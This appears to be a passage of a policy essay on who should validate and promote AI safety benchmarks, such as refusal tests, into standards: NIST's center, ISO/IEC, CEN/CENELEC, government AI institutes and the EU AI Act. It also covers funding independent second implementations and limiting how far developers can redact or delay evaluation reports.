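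The US government's main AI testing center is NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST's page on the center, it makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons. It also helps industry develop voluntary standards.

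Its guide to automated benchmark evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, still appears to be a draft. The comment period ended in March, and NIST's list of AI news had no notice of a final version as of 5 December. The center has since moved on to uplift, meaning how much a system improves what a person can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announces a draft guide to measuring it, with comments open until 22 February 2027. These guides advise people on running evaluations and don't certify particular benchmarks, so they need no rule about second implementations.

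NIST's other projects don't fill the gap. In August, NIST (2026) announced TEVV-Athlon, a framework that people can customize for many kinds of AI application. A hospital can sensibly customize a test to learn whether a product suits its patients, but hospitals that customize it differently can't compare their scores.

CAISSI has also begun to lend its name to other people's benchmarks. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help government agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. Scale also made SWE-Bench Pro, a coding test; OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken. That is a good reason to ask for an outside audit of DualChem, though it isn't evidence against it. A busy official could easily mistake a partnership with a government center for a maturity level, which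 it is not.

CAISI would be an awkward choice to decide which benchmarks become international standards. Its duties include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards. A European regulator would probably not accept its decision on the status of a benchmark that an American company had just failed.

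The international standards organizations ISO and IEC have a joint committee on AI, SC 42. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), a report for NIST, quotes their definition of a standard as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body". A note to the definition says that standards should be based on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. But the note is advice, and approval depends on votes by national members. ISO and IEC have no general requirement for two implementations or a record of use.

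According to an undated MLCommons post, ISO/IEC 42119-2, on testing AI systems, and ISO/IEC 42119-3, on verification and validation, had reached the publication stage. Both cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardized testing. ISO/IEC 42119-8, on how to build good benchmarks and assess generative AI, was still in development.

A company could truthfully advertise that its model had done well on a benchmark "cited in ISO standards", even though being cited as an example doesn't show that the benchmark passed a test of quality. MLCommons is also helping to write 42119-8, which will describe what makes a benchmark good. The post repeats the saying that standards are made by those in the room. MLCommons has relevant experience and is open about its role, but somebody else should decide whether AILuminate meets the finished standard.

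NIST also hopes to influence this work. It is preparing a "zero draft" on AI testing, a text it writes with public input before formal standardization begins. Its outline for the draft was meant to fit with current and future ISO/IEC standards. If the final text included a rule about second implementations, ISO and IEC could adopt that rule instead of writing their own.

CEN and CENELEC are the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, and their standards also depend on consensus and national votes. Their joint AI committee works mainly on the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and not on safety benchmarks for general-purpose models. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) point out in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* that CEN has a cooperation agreement with ISO and a permanent seat on a forum that advises the European Commission under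 the Act. An international document on benchmarks, good or bad, could therefore reach European law fairly directly.

NAAIMES, the network of government AI institutes, is the only candidate that regularly runs the same test in several places. Its joint exercises exposed differences in software, prompts and judges, which is most of what a promotion panel would want to know, but the network doesn't use these exercises to promote benchmarks. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a July meeting in Seoul, held as the network completed its first guidance document, where members discussed their methods with industry and civil society groups.

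*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to inspect a benchmark's items, find out how others have validated and used it, and compare automated scores with human judgments. These are steps toward judging evidence from use. But the guidance does not cover building evaluations or interpreting their results, and it explicitly excludes refusal tests.

| Organization | Main work, late 2026 | Second implementation required? | Evidence from use required? | How it reaches decisions |
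|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLCommons | Develops and runs AILuminate | No | No | Consensus in an open working group |
| NIST and CAISSI | Voluntary guides; evaluations of models | No | No | Staff decide after public comment |
| ISO/IEC | Written standards on AI testing | No | No, though standards should reflect experience | Consensus and national votes |
| CEN and CENELEC | Standards to support the AI Act | No | No | Consensus and national votes |
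| NAAIMES | Joint tests; advice for evaluators | No, though members compare results | No, but evaluators should look for it | Agreement among government institutes |

The most practical arrangement would probably divide the work among several bodies. MLCommons or a university could write the test, and an institute from the network could build the second implementation. A small panel that had worked on neither would decide whether to promote the test. ISO and IEC could publish the general method once it was stable, but their committees are too slow to approve each new batch of prompts.

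Such a panel needs independent members, money and a reason for people to care about its decisions. People might care if the decisions carried legal or commercial weight.

### What a status could be worth

Standard status is most likely to carry legal weight in the EU, where the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them. According to Paskov and colleagues, these evaluations can lead the EU's AI Office to demand more information, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and ask for safety measures. The Act also provides for fines and for removing a model from the market.

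The Act leaves the details of evaluation to a code of practice, published in July 2025. Companies can sign the code and use it to show that they are meeting their obligations. Otherwise, they have to show this in some other way. According to a footnote in the NAAIMES guidance, Appendix 3 of the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

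Evidence gathered for promotion would help with all three, though to different degrees. Paskov and colleagues, whose paper came out before the code, define reproducibility as getting consistent results with the same data, methods, code and conditions. Rerunning the first team's program would be enough for that. A second implementation would also provide evidence of internal validity, meaning that the result is true of the model in the test and not a product of faulty methods. If two separately written harnesses produce the same refusal rate, that rate is less likely to be the result of a bug in one of them.

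External validity is whether a test's result holds outside the test. To reach the top level, a benchmark would need a record of forecasts and outcomes, which is direct evidence about external validity. A company could therefore give the AI Office the benchmark's promotion file instead of making a new case for the test. The company would still have to show that it had run the test properly and that its model and use fell within the benchmark's stated scope.

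The code doesn't tie any duty to a maturity level, so for now a status could only serve as evidence. A harmonised standard, which CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request to support a law, would have a stronger legal effect. Under the AI Act, a company that follows such a standard is presumed to meet the obligations the standard covers. If a weak refusal test became part of one, a company with a good score would have a presumption in its favor, and the AI Office would have to explain why the score was misleading. This is a strong reason to keep drafts and provisional benchmarks out of harmonised standards.

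The status could also matter commercially. NIST's news list includes an agreement under which its center will support evaluations when the US government buys AI through a program called USAi. If a purchasing office accepted only promoted benchmarks, companies would have a reason to run them even if no law required it. Private customers and insurers could set the same condition in contracts.

A secret test can't qualify as a standard under this requirement, because outsiders can't build a second implementation of a test they have never seen described. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported in August that the US government had completed a framework for testing advanced models but had disclosed neither the document nor its metrics. Officials may have good security reasons for hiding parts of it, but outsiders would have to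 take the results on trust.

### Should regulators cite tests early?

The argument for early standards is that officials need something to refer to. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) drew lessons for AI from banking, workplace safety, cybersecurity, green building and medical devices. It found that standards give companies and regulators a common language and help governments write rules for new technology. OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, relies heavily on the work of consensus bodies instead of trying to invent new standards.

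A regulator with no test to cite may write a vague rule such as "evaluate the model adequately", and each company will then choose its own test. Citing a test early could also improve it, because once scores matter, companies have a reason to look for faults in it and more people will be willing to pay for a second implementation.

Laws change much more slowly than benchmarks. Narayanan and colleagues report that an OSHA rule can take 10 to 12 years. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. At that rate, seven benchmarks could be released and dropped, one after another, while an agency wrote one rule. Paskov and colleagues warn that rigid standards could be harmful in a field that changes this fast. They propose a task force of independent experts within the EU's institutions to keep evaluation standards up to date.

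There is also no good way to tell whether an AI standard has worked. Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring how standards affect innovation and trust. She also notes that governments can use technical standards as trade barriers. For example, a European rule based on a test that only European laboratories could run might keep out foreign models without making anyone safer.

A weak test does the most damage when a rule sets a pass mark for its score. Suppose a law had required a refusal rate of at least 90% on the first version of the refusal test. The model in the earlier example would have passed with one team's software, which gave 92.5%, and failed with the other's, which gave 85.9%, so the company would naturally have used the first team's software.

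Regulators could require companies to run a draft benchmark and publish the scores, which would produce useful data even if the test later turned out to be faulty. They could wait to set a pass mark until the benchmark reached the top level.

A rule could avoid outdated references by naming the risk and the required level instead of a particular test. A public register would list the benchmarks that currently qualify. When a benchmark expired, a company using it would switch to another on the register or, if there was none, give the regulator other evidence.

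This solution creates a legal problem, because the panel that controls the register would in effect be changing the law. US federal agencies can generally incorporate only a fixed edition of an outside standard into their regulations, partly for this reason. A regulator could keep control by confirming each addition itself. Removals should take effect at once, since waiting for confirmation would leave a discredited test in force.

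### Who pays for the second implementation

Companies usually implement an IETF protocol because they want to use or sell the result. A second implementation of a refusal test has no such market. Its main product is a report that either confirms the first version was right or gives an unwelcome list of its mistakes. Every developer, customer and regulator who uses the test benefits from that report, so each would prefer that someone else pay for it.

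The benchmark's authors could pay, but they would be tempted to hire friends or a team that expected more work from them. A developer whose model scores well would have a similar interest in a comparison that succeeded. A pooled fund would be better. Suppose two engineers work for six months and the total cost, including access to the models, is $300,000. Ten developers that want to quote the status could pay $30,000 each, which is trivial beside the cost of training a model. (The figures are guesses, and coding agents should make the work cheaper.)

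The funding terms matter more than the amount. The benchmark body should choose the second team and pay it the same fee whether or not the scores match. A bonus for a successful promotion would give the team a reason to stop looking for differences. The fund should collect developers' contributions before the comparison begins, so that no developer can cancel after a bad result.

Government money would reduce dependence on industry, especially for tests of rare and severe harms that few customers ask about. But governments have conflicts of interest too, since they may want their national companies to look good or may be large customers themselves. The best a benchmark body can do is probably to take money from more than one source and publish the amounts.

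Narayanan and colleagues also recommend that an independent body study how to accredit the organizations that certify compliance with AI standards, so that all of them apply a standard in the same way. For benchmarks, an accreditor could have each evaluator score the same set of saved responses. The accreditor could then identify any evaluator that was consistently more lenient than the others before it took on customers and had a reason to please them.

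### Who may publish a bad result

An independent evaluator is of little use if the company can suppress its findings. The danger is greatest when the evaluator depends on the company for access. CAISI's agreements with developers, for example, are voluntary. Epoch AI had good terms for its test of Grok 4, since xAI paid for the work but had no control over what Epoch AI published.

An evaluator embedded in the company, with access similar to its staff's, could supply evidence from real use that outsiders can't get. It might be able to check whether the refusal test's forecast came true, if its agreement covered the relevant data. Embedded evaluators are less suited to building a test's second implementation, because they may work closely with the company's engineers and learn how its software resolves doubtful cases. That makes it harder to build a version from the text alone.

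An embedded evaluator would also be in a weaker position than a bank examiner. A company that disliked a report could send away an evaluator it had invited in, whereas a bank can't dismiss its examiner for that reason, because the examiner works for a public authority with legal power over the bank. If one organization worked inside several companies, its mistakes or blind spots could affect the evidence from all of them.

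A company with the right to redact evidence from a report could hide a great deal, even without a veto over the report. It might have a good reason to redact evidence, such as keeping its methods from rivals, but readers couldn't check the conclusions.

A benchmark body needs rules on what a developer may remove from an evaluation report, because a score is useful only if people can compare it with others. A developer could ask to remove dangerous prompts, users' data and security details, but not the score, the margin of error, the model version or the outcome of a forecast. The evaluator should mark every redaction and state whether the missing material would change the conclusion.

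Delays need a limit too. A company might reasonably want 30 days to fix a flaw that criminals could exploit, but an open-ended delay could hide a bad score until after the model's release. If the two sides disagreed about a redaction or a delay, a member of the appeals panel could read the full report in confidence and decide. Meanwhile, the public register would show that the company had run the test and that a result was withheld.
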